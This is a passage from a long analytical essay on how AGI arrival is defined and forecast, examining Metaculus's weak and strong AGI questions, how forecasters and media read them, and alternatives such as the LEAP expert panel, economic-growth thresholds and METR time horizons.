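Cotra agreed with Linch that the weaker definition probably explained some of the gap. She added that 2035 seemed reasonable for AI as Metaculus defined it, and that her own best guess might be even sooner. On the same evidence, she thus put at least 20 years between a system that passes the weak question's tests and one that transforms the world. Her dates come from before ChatGPT and are now outdated, but passing those tests and transforming the world are still different events.

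The 2024 comment and a similar one from 2025 explain why a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most people who work at a desk. Most of a worker's value lies in carrying a project through over weeks, learning how a particular workplace operates, and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. The tests are short by comparison, and good scores on benchmark questions may not carry over even to short tasks in a real job.

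This criticism is fair for the weak question but overstated for the strong one. The strong question includes one long task, assembling a model Ferrari, though that task comes with instructions. An employee who has to work out what needs doing faces a different kind of difficulty, which only the conversation test could touch on.

The 2025 commenter also identified the assumption on which the dispute depends, that any system that passed the strong question's tests could replace almost any knowledge worker, or could do so after another year or two of ordinary progress. The commenter called this "a highly substantive assumption", and it is, because it implies that the abilities the tests cover arrive at about the same time as those they omit. The record so far is against that, since models had mastered most of the exams by the time *A Definition of AGI* found them weak at storing new long-term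 memories.

Colbourn and fergusq argued about danger instead of jobs. fergusq wrote that none of the indicators implies that a system meeting them would be dangerous to humanity. That claim holds, since passing the tests doesn't establish that a system is dangerous. But fergusq also reasoned that because the tasks are harmless, a system able to do them would be harmless too unless one adds further assumptions. That doesn't follow, because passing a test doesn't show what else a system can do. For example, some people who pass a harmless chemistry exam could make explosives.

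Colbourn accepted that his post had skipped a step and added it. He wrote that AGI would automate AI development, which would quickly lead to a superintelligent AI that would kill everyone. When fergusq pointed out that the indicators had nothing to do with improving AI, Colbourn replied that they were about reaching human level at nearly every kind of work, including AI research.

This assumes that any system that passes the tests has the abilities the word "AGI" suggests. Of the eight criteria, only the interview-level programming problems are close to AI research, and researchers also have to choose which experiments are worth running. If half of the systems that might pass in a given year could also automate AI research, a 10% chance of passing becomes a 5% chance of the event Colbourn fears, before accounting for doubt about the later steps. A 5% chance of extinction would still be alarming,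 so the correction affects the forecast more than his call to act on small probabilities.

### Large effects before anyone passes

If by 2029 AI could do any job that people do at a computer, but no robot built the model Ferrari until 2035, the strong question would stay open for those six years. The 2024 commenter who complained about the short tests also made this point. The commenter conceded that some reasonable definitions of AGI include manual skill, but said that a system that could do all knowledge work without controlling a robot would still be "quite transformative".

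The argument needs three premises. First, a question stays open until one system passes every test, as its text makes plain. Second, at least one test requires an ability that has little to do with most of the work AI could do. This is hard to deny for assembling the model car, and it is also true of hiding one's identity from a judge. The third premise, where the argument could fail, is that AI could do enough work without that ability to transform the world.

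One reason for doubt is that the remaining physical work could limit total output. If desk work is half of all labour and AI does it at no cost, the people it frees could move into physical jobs. If production needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, this would at most double output. A doubling would be very large, but the industrial revolution eventually raised output per person more than tenfold. Without capable robots at the start, AI could match that only by speeding up research enough to bring better robots soon afterwards. The transformation would then start before AI passed the car test, but perhaps not long before.

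The weak question doesn't require a robot, but it too could resolve after general intelligence arrives, because it resolves only if somebody builds a system that passes its tests. A company might have a model that does the work of its whole staff and see no reason to train it to imitate a person or play the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

Colbourn raised another difficulty when he tried to think of a better criterion. The ability that matters most for his purposes is doing AI research as well as the top staff of AI companies. But if that ability quickly leads to disaster, the demonstration that settles the question may come too late to prevent it. A public forecast of such an event could still be useful beforehand, though scoring it afterwards would have little value. A harmless test has an advantage if systems really do pass it earlier.

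### Whether the choice of tests is arbitrary

Aguirre and Barnett could each have chosen four other tests and called the result general AI. Cotra described a pattern in AI benchmarks that helps explain their choices. Researchers select tests that are hard but doable for the current generation of models, then create harder ones once models do extremely well, perhaps several times over. Winogrande and Montezuma's Revenge were both hard but doable in about 2019. The weak question fixed its tests at one round of this cycle, so they reflect what was difficult for AI then.

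Cotra's 20-year gap between definitions suggests that different sensible bundles of criteria can give very different dates. A forecaster can also be right about AI in general and still lose because a system never entered the last room of a game. Cotra cited this fear of "losing on a technicality" as one reason people with opposing views of AI struggle to agree on bets.

Defenders of the criteria can accept these criticisms. One participant in the 2024 exchange, who thought the Metaculus dates much too early, agreed that the questions don't fully match AGI but said this was partly because the word covers many different concepts. Any fixed list would disappoint somebody. A somewhat arbitrary list still gives forecasters an event with a specific date and a score that doesn't depend on whose idea of intelligence wins. An age of majority is similarly arbitrary, but courts find it more useful than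 judging each defendant's maturity.

The comparison with age makes the Metaculus questions look stricter than they are, because a birth certificate settles a person's age. The exams are almost as clear-cut, but the conversation and the game leave so much to the judges that the questions have only part of the strictness that is supposed to justify the arbitrary choice.

A more modest defence is that the bundle of tests can track change without defining what matters. The 2025 comment criticised an organisation for citing the strong question in a post about its new strategy. A member of its staff agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI", but the organisation had included it mainly to show how far the forecasts had moved in a few years. The tests don't have to be the right ones for that purpose.

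Forecasts made at different times are comparable only if the criteria stay the same, but Metaculus has since dropped the limit on SAT exams from one question and the 75% floor from the other. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article The Decoder published after GPT-4 appeared, reports that the weak question had grown from about 20 forecasters to 747. It now has about 1,800. Some of the movement in the medians came from these changes in the criteria and the forecasters.

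### Whether forecasters answer the text or the title

All of these defences assume that forecasters are predicting when an AI will pass the tests. If some of them instead give their date for AGI, the published median describes neither event. Suppose half of the forecasters read the criteria and spread their probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, which gives a median at the start of 2029. The other half use their own definition of AGI and spread their probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2047, which gives a median at the start of 2037. The combined median falls around the end of April 2030, and a reader cannot work out the two groups' medians from that date alone.

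Doubts about whether the criteria measure general intelligence are nearly as old as the questions. In October 2020, in a comment on Linch's post, matthew.vandermerwe wrote that the criteria differed a lot from the standard meanings of AGI and that it was unclear what proportion of forecasters had read "this fine print". jacobpfau replied that most Metaculus users were probably used to noticing how a question's wording differs from its intent.

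The way forecasters treat short-term questions gives jacobpfau some support. Linch described a 2020 question about a figure due for an update on a Sunday. Many forecasters correctly guessed that the update would be late and answered "the letter rather than the spirit of the question". Metaculus then resolved the question as ambiguous. Those forecasters had read the question closely, but they were going to be scored within days, while forecasters on the weak question may have to wait a decade to be rewarded for doing the same.

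In December 2023, a commenter called JWS criticized the forecasters in a comment on Yarrow Bouchard's forum post *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (2023). Metaculus resolves questions on strict criteria, so anyone who thinks that weakly general AI is near, but that it would fail the listed tests, should give a later date than the crowd. The crowd's date was early. JWS estimated that about 20% of forecasters expected weak AGI during 2024, even though a language model would almost certainly have seen more than the permitted number of SAT exams.

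Some forecasters might have had in mind a different kind of AI that learns from less data. If so, JWS argued, news about language models shouldn't have moved the forecast so much. This is the most useful part of the argument because anyone can observe how the forecast moved. It isn't conclusive, since a forecaster could reasonably take a better language model as a sign that AI in general is speeding up, or bet that Metaculus would eventually drop the data limit.

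In the same exchange, JWS was arguing with a commenter called Ryan, who already thought the weak question a very poor definition and suggested testing models on a newer SAT. When JWS quoted the limit on SAT exams, Ryan answered "Good to know!" and said that it changed his view of whether the event would happen soon. This is a small piece of evidence, but if someone who had criticised the question hadn't noticed one of its hardest conditions, many casual forecasters probably hadn't either.

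The removal of that condition gives a rough test of how seriously the whole crowd took it. Forecasters who had read the criteria carefully should have moved their dates much earlier. The median date for weak AGI was in 2027 in mid-2024, when the limit was still in place, and September 2027 in October 2026, after it had been removed. In between, it was as late as August 2028. The crowd may have ignored the clause throughout. Or forecasters may always have expected the conversation or the game to be the last criterion met, in which case removing the SAT limit would rightly have changed little. The similar medians before and after fit both explanations, but they are hard to reconcile with a crowd that took the limit as seriously as JWS did.

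A forecaster who ignored the SAT limit and gave an early date now has a better forecast than one who read the question's text in 2023 and expected a long delay.

The weak question's change of title is another possible test. If forecasters respond to the title rather than the criteria, a less ambitious title should have made their dates earlier. According to The Decoder, the weak question's median moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, a period that appears to include the change. Over the same year, the median for the strong question, which kept its criteria and its more ambitious title, moved from mid-2057 to October 2031.

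The forecast for the strong question moved 26 years earlier, and the forecast for the weak question moved 17 years earlier. In proportion to the time remaining, though, the weak question's forecast moved further. Assuming that the article dates from spring 2023, the remaining wait shrank to about a seventh of its previous length for the weak question and about a quarter for the strong one. Because the two comparisons disagree, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those same months, the new title may or may not have had an effect.

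Inconsistent medians are the other common evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had claimed credit for implicitly predicting that the Metaculus date would fall again after its drop in April 2022. A commenter on LessWrong answered that most forecasters on the site would have predicted the same, since the median is so volatile, and in passing listed problems that forecasters on the site know about:

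- An AI question with tougher criteria can have an earlier median than one with easier criteria.
- On one question, 14% of the probability sat at the end of the range although the text ruled that outcome out.
- The AGI forecast gave a 4% chance that AGI had already arrived.

The 4% can be reasonable, since the answer may be a date long before the ruling. The 14% can't be justified that way, and it is the closest this evidence comes to measuring how much of a forecast doesn't take the text into account. But it comes from a single unnamed question, and one cause could be the slider, which makes it easy to leave probability at the edge by accident.

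The commenter blamed a lack of time. Only 601 people had more than 1,000 points on the site, a total that one user had reached with forecasts on six questions. There were thousands of questions, each with a lot of text, and every forecast needed regular updates. Even a conscientious forecaster will skim under those conditions. Another reply in the thread described how much the median had moved for the general AI question, apparently the strong one. It went from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, a seven-year delay that no setback in AI that summer explains, and was March 2038 when the reply appeared.

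Some forecasters copy the crowd, so they may not need to read the criteria. jacobpfau had noticed people "piling in on the median" on some questions. Pablo Stafforini, another commenter, thought this could be sensible modesty in people without the time to do better. jacobpfau agreed that copying usually improves an individual's forecast, but said that it dilutes the views of those who know more and makes the median look more reliable than it is. Nobody outside Metaculus can tell how many of the forecasts behind the date come from people who interpreted the four tests for themselves.

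A survey could settle much of this, though nobody seems to have run one. It would only need to ask forecasters to name the four tests and to say, alongside their answer, when they expect AGI by their own definition. Asking for their reasons would also reveal copying. jacobpfau suggested a similar idea, a version of Metaculus where users label every update as a new calculation, a move to the median or a response to news.

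Better wording alone wouldn't solve the problem, judging by another Metaculus question that fergusq discussed. That question is about AI that can design other AI, which is closer to what worries Colbourn. It resolves when a system could, on request, build a programming system that can write a speech transcription program "from scratch". Some commenters on the page thought current models already qualified, because they can write a short standard training script and run it on public data. Others apparently took "from scratch" to mean inventing a new design. The question's background text is about AI that improves itself, but the condition doesn't require the new system to be better than the old one. Even forecasters who read the condition carefully could have been forecasting different events.

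### How the forecasts get retold

People who repeat a forecast have even less reason to read the criteria. The Decoder's article mentions the unified system, the 24 rooms and the two-hour Turing test, so its writer clearly did read them, but the article still changes several other conditions.

| What the Metaculus questions require | What The Decoder reported |
|---|---|
| Four tests, each easy for a typical college-educated person | Doing every task that a typical college graduate can easily do |
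| Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, with other mathematics problems allowed | Solving the SAT's mathematics section without explicit training |
| Assembling a 1:8 scale model car from written instructions, with one demonstration as proof | Assembling a car from a demonstration or written instructions |
| Solving interview-level programming problems | Passing challenging intelligence tests |

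The most serious mistake is in the first row. Aguirre wrote that the four tests are all easy for a graduate, and The Decoder turned this into a requirement to do everything that a graduate finds easy. That would include planning a holiday, looking after a child and learning a new job, and a system that could do all this would deserve to be called "human-like". The Decoder also changed the purpose of the demonstration, from proof for the administrators to a lesson for the robot.

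The headline then left out the word "weak", which is in the article's first sentence, and presented a median as a prediction. January 2026 has since passed without the question resolving. A reader who remembers only the headline will conclude that the crowd was wrong about human-like AI, but the crowd hadn't forecast its arrival.

Linch had commented on this kind of error in Cotra's session two years earlier. He thought readers were partly at fault, but that forecasters and Metaculus should do more to make the intuitive meaning of a headline question match its specification. Metaculus did give the weak question a more modest title before The Decoder's article appeared. In February 2026, the strong question's web address still contained the words "date of artificial general intelligence".

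Careful researchers make the mistake too. John Halstead's *Climate change & longtermism* (2022), a book-length report written as research for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, cited the Metaculus forecast as a date for AI that is better than humans at all relevant tasks. When a reader objected, Halstead answered that he had thought this was what AGI meant. He agreed that the criteria didn't state it explicitly but had taken it as implied, and he asked whether he should change the report.

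The reader replied that this depended on whether forecasters followed the criteria or the question's "vibe", and expected the criteria to matter quite a bit. The reader added that someone could believe the gap between the two is very small, but would need an argument for that in addition to the forecast. Halstead's assumption was natural for a non-specialist, since nearly everyone who quotes the forecast calls it a forecast of AGI.

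Averaging forecasts can hide the same mismatch. In its review of AI timelines, the research group Epoch AI gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 among judgement-based forecasts, more than it gave Cotra. If the Metaculus share came from one of the AGI questions, the average combined a date for passing four tests with a date for transforming the world.

In a footnote to the longer document behind its post, the organisation with the new strategy had warned that the Metaculus definition includes robotics and leaves out long-term planning, but the staff cut the footnote from the forum version for brevity. When somebody in the thread asked for a better forecast to show people new to the subject, one person mentioned a recent report without having read it. Another reply was "I don't know of anything better right now."

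## Other ways to define the arrival of AGI

Aguirre's and Barnett's bundles are two of many ways to define the arrival of AGI as an event with a date. No definition does well on all three criteria that matter in comparing them: whether anyone can check that the event has happened, whether someone could bring it about without building what the forecasters had in mind, and whether people would care if it happened.

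### Other tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 169 people forecast catastrophes and related events. Eighty of them were superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the other 89 were experts on AI or other risks. According to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, one question asked when the first unified AI system meeting four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The system had to be able to:

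- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions across diverse fields of expertise with high competency
- solve the interview-level problems in APPS with high competency
- learn Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours or less of real-time play

This is Barnett's strong question, except that Aguirre's video game replaces the model car. The short wording leaves out the pass marks, which were in a longer set of rules.

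Hadshar places the tournament's bundle between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. That is reasonable, although a robot could in principle assemble the model Ferrari and still fail at Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 for both the experts and the nine AI specialists among them. When the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for the strong question was 2040. A difference in wording can't explain why the superforecasters' median was 20 years later than that of Metaculus users, because the superforecasters were forecasting the easier bundle.

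*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports the result as a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 "using the same definition as Metaculus". The definition was similar, but it left out the robot requirement.

All of these forecasts predate ChatGPT, which came out a month later, and the participants are not updating them.

Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, built on a Metaculus question to define AGI by a single test. AGI arrives when somebody develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. Like Barnett's 2022 test, this is simpler than a bundle of tests and harder to train for narrowly. But the system's makers may know it has been developed long before anyone else does, and the test requires experts to be on call. The group gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050.

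### Declarations

A question could resolve on the day a major AI company first declares that it has built AGI. This would be the easiest criterion to check, since a press release would be enough, but also the easiest to manipulate, because a company could declare AGI just before selling shares.

A trader on Manifold's Turing test market doubted that anyone was planning a proper test, and thought the market's best chance of resolving was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede their bet. A concession would be better evidence than a company's claim about its own system because the person conceding would lose by it, though a bettor could also concede just because they had lost interest.

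Another approach is to let a named outside expert decide. The 2022 tournament also asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median estimates were 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A company would find this test hard to game because Bostrom has no product to sell. But he was born in 1973 and would be about 127 in 2100. Forecasters who gave 75% must have assumed that he would live that long or that someone would replace him, or else they estimated only whether AGI would exist.

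A panel avoids depending on one person. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which the event was that more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. They would judge by a fixed definition. AGI is a commercially available system that

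- can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by how people performed in 2025
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour

Fixing the human standard at 2025 stops it from rising as workers start to use AI. The word "every" makes the result depend on the job the AI does worst, much as a bundle of tests depends on the hardest one. A system that beats lawyers, accountants and programmers still fails if it lags behind good psychotherapists. "Commercially available" excludes a system that a company keeps for its own use, even if that system runs the company. The cost limit is so generous that if an hour of a lawyer's time costs $100, an AI that charges $500 for the same work qualifies, though few clients would hire it.

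The definition is much closer to what people mean by AGI than the four tests are, and nobody can train a model on a list of questions to satisfy it. But it would be hard to check, because no one can measure every occupation and the panelists would have to vote on their impressions. It's also unclear who would vote. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that started in 2025, while the question runs to 2100. Unless somebody extends or reconvenes the panel, it will have disbanded long before then.

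Forecasting how a panel will vote also differs from forecasting what will happen. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal worked through the difference for an earlier LEAP question about whether AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

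The distortion goes the other way at high probabilities. If the panel is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance that it will ever declare AGI must believe there is an 87.5% chance that AGI will exist, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8.

That earlier question actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid", but the first version of the institute's report described the answers as the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the text after titotal and another critic raised the problem, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The institute defends asking about the panel because people may never agree on how fast AI progressed, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, and titotal's suggestion of also asking how fast AI will progress would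 add one line to the survey.

### Effects on the economy

The arrival of AGI can also be defined by economic growth, which nobody can train a model to fake. One common threshold is a year in which world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. At 15% a year, output doubles about every five years, compared with more than 20 years at recent rates. Comparing with the highest earlier year excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If output fell from 100 to 80 in a disaster and then rose to 95, it would have grown by 19%, but it would still be below the threshold of 115.

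Another way to define the arrival of AGI is by economic growth above a set threshold. Such growth would certainly matter, and it can be checked because statistical agencies already publish the figures. But it could come many years after the AI that caused it. The definition would also exclude an AI that raised growth only to 10% a year, even though output would then double about every seven years. And it would count a boom that had some other cause.

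Transformative AI, an older concept, is AI that causes changes comparable to the industrial revolution. This definition specifies the cause of the changes but gives no obvious arrival date. For example, the AI of 2030 might be able to transform the economy over ten years if progress stopped there, while the AI of 2031 might do it in one. The transformation would then happen in 2032 because of the newer system, though the older one would eventually have caused it too. A forecaster could defend 2030, 2031 or 2032 as the arrival date. The date depends on both the technology and how fast businesses and governments adopt it.

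### Work that AI takes over

A more direct approach is to ask when AI does a particular kind of work. The usual candidates are an automated coder, which could do all of an AI company's programming, and an automated AI researcher, which could do the rest of the company's research as well. Both matter because they could speed up AI progress.

The evidence comes mostly from the companies and is easy to misread. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses Anthropic's published figures that its Claude models write 80% of the code the company merges and that each member of staff ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. If both figures cover the same code, staff write 20% of it themselves, which is 1.6 times as much per person as they shipped before. Claude would then have added a great deal of code without replacing any. A question that resolved when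 AI wrote 80% of a company's code would therefore have resolved while its programmers were still writing at least as much code as before.

A better condition would be that the company could dismiss its programmers and keep working at the same pace, but a company is unlikely to try that just to settle a forecast.

Research is even harder to measure. Anthropic picked cases in which its researchers believed they had taken a wrong direction, and found that its model would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Wiblin reports that the figure was only 20% in cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well. AI systems did the judging in both sets of cases.

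AI models do worse on tests of whole jobs than on tests of separate tasks. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of work tasks from 44 professions, AI graders now prefer a human's answer to that of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, the same model completed everything in about 3% of tasks. The company Andon Labs has also put AI models in charge of real businesses. Its café in Stockholm opened with $18,000 in the bank and had $2,000 two months later. Its San Francisco shop went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

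Whether an AI can run a shop at a profit would make a decent forecasting question, because an accountant could check the answer and people would understand it. The test would need many shops, because a single success might be luck. A single failure would also be weak evidence against the AI, since most new cafés fail under human managers too.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks take human professionals and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. A forecaster could define the arrival of AGI as the point when this horizon reaches a chosen length, such as a month of work.

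The measure moves gradually, so people can see the threshold coming. But by mid-2026 METR had no tasks long enough for the best models, and Wiblin could say only that these models often complete work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours. If the horizon were 16 hours and kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working month of 160 hours in about 13 months. Confirming that would require tasks of that length and people to do them for comparison. Timing one person on each of 100 such tasks would take more than eight years of labour.

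The tasks are also unrepresentative. They are cleanly specified problems in software, machine learning and security, where a computer can check the result, so companies can train models intensively. The human professionals are new to each codebase, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases.

A model that succeeds half the time overall may still fail some tasks on every attempt. METR's rule of thumb is that when a model averages 50% success across a group of tasks, it always succeeds at a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate only to about two thirds.

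A stricter version requires 80% success. The LEAP experts' median year for an eight-hour horizon at that success rate was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours required 2.4 doublings, which would take about ten months if the horizon doubled every four months. For the record to reach eight hours only at the end of 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to nearly two years. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly what the experts had expected by the end of the year.

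### Forecasting something narrower than AGI

Some people who work on AI forecasting would rather drop AGI as a target. They object that the word is vague, though any operational definition can fix that. They also argue that people should worry about how well a system does particular things, such as finding security flaws or designing new AI systems, rather than how general it is. DeepMind's Gato was general in the sense that it did hundreds of unrelated things, but it caused little alarm.

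These abilities will probably arrive at different times, and the order matters for planning. A bank preparing for automated hacking needs to know when it will arrive. A government that expects AI to speed up research needs to know how much time will pass between the first useful research assistant and the first system that works alone. A single date for AGI gives neither of them this information. The strictest definitions, which require machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people, would also be met too late to help with almost any decision.

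Narrow questions also resolve soon enough for people to learn from them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late 2025 survey that included predictions of scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. AI models scored higher than most forecasters had expected. Forecasters can learn from such a mistake within months, and outsiders can learn whose forecasts to discount.

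Choosing the abilities is difficult. Nobody knows exactly which ones a dangerous or transformative system will have, so a list written today could miss the important one, as the tests of 2020 missed long-term memory. Narrow questions also become dated. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about the year a language model will be able to take in a million words at once, which sounded more remarkable when the list came out than it does now.

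A better question on the same list is when AI will generate most of the design behind at least 15% of new American patents. This measures something valuable, but American law requires a human inventor, so applicants have a reason to play down the AI's part. Patents also usually take two years or more to grant, so the answer would reflect inventions made some time earlier. A council would settle the question with its best estimate.

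Delay in confirming an event is a more serious objection when the event is dangerous. Some writers propose forecasting the "point of no return", the day after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. That date is extremely important but very hard to check, because people might lose their influence gradually rather than on a single day. By the time everyone agreed that it had gone, the answer would be useless. Automated AI research has a milder version of the same problem, since a company could keep it secret for months while the effects built up.

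People could still act on a forecast before such an event. But to warn others in time, they would also need earlier signs, such as the length of tasks an AI can complete or whether it can run a profitable shop, and an argument connecting those signs to the danger.

### Why the dates differ by decades

The most comparable recent medians come from the spring and summer of 2026.

| Event | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Median |
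|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | Metaculus users | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Strong question | Metaculus users | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates had moved to September 2027 and November 2030 by late October, which widened the gap further.

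The panel's dates assume that the vote will go that way before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Dropping that assumption also makes the dates later, moving the date for a 50% chance from 2050 to around 2057. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and 62.5% is halfway between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2057 date is approximate because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.

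The second and third rows of the table differ in both the event being forecast and the people forecasting it, so the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 is not simply a disagreement over when AGI will arrive. Separating the two effects would require asking the LEAP experts the strong question. If they answered 2040, the difference in forecasters would account for eight of the 18 years and the difference in definition for the other ten. No such survey seems to exist.

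Older evidence suggests that both differences are large. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' median answers to the same question were 14 years apart. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views on the risks over four months of debate, even with rewards for good arguments.

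Forecasts depend on which people are asked, even among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. For example, two experts would produce that split if one centred her forecast on 2040 and the other on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. A panel with more people like the first would report a much earlier median. Metaculus users choose whether to take part, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI.

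The same forecasters give different answers under different definitions of AGI. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that AI would pass the four-test bundle by 2060. When the organisers surveyed them again afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or to an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance to a year of 15% growth by 2070. In 2026, the LEAP experts forecast a 20-year gap between an eight-hour time horizon and a vote that AGI exists.

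The follow-up survey also shows how easily this method can produce unreliable answers. It offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it as had forecast the bundle. Hadshar found some answers inconsistent. The experts' median chance of a year of 15% growth was 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100, though the chance by 2100 can't be lower. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, yet 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

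A better survey would show each person all the definitions together, ask for the same kind of answer to each, and point out contradictions before accepting the answers. It would also vary the order to test whether the first definition people see influences their other answers. Until somebody runs such a survey, two forecasts with the same date don't show agreement either. A trader on Manifold once noted that Manifold's Turing test market and Metaculus both pointed to 2030 but used different definitions.

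### The definitions compared

| Definition | Can anyone check it? | Can somebody game it? | Does it track what people care about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | Exams yes; conversation and game need judgement | Yes, by training for the exams and the game | Weakly |
| Strong question | Mostly, once a robot builds the car | Exams yes; the conversation and car are harder | Partly, and perhaps years late because of the car |
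| Tournament's four tests (2022) | As for the weak question | Exams and game yes; the conversation is harder | Partly, without the delay for robotics |
| One long Turing test against a strong opponent | Yes, if somebody organises it | Hard | Partly; it also rewards imitation |
| Company announcement | Very easily | Very easily | Only as far as the company is honest |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Yes, while he is alive and willing | Hard | As far as his judgement is good |
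| Vote of the LEAP panel | Yes, if the panel still exists | Hard | Closely for desk work; omits physical work |
| World output 15% above its previous peak | Yes, after a delay | No | Closely, but very late |
| Automated coder or AI researcher | Mostly from inside the company | Yes, if the measure is a share of code | Closely, for people worried about rapid progress |
| METR time horizon of a chosen length | Not beyond about a day of work in 2026 | Partly, by training on similar tasks | Partly; it covers clean software tasks |
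| 15% of US patents for AI designs | Only by a council's estimate | Applicants may hide AI's part | Yes, for invention |
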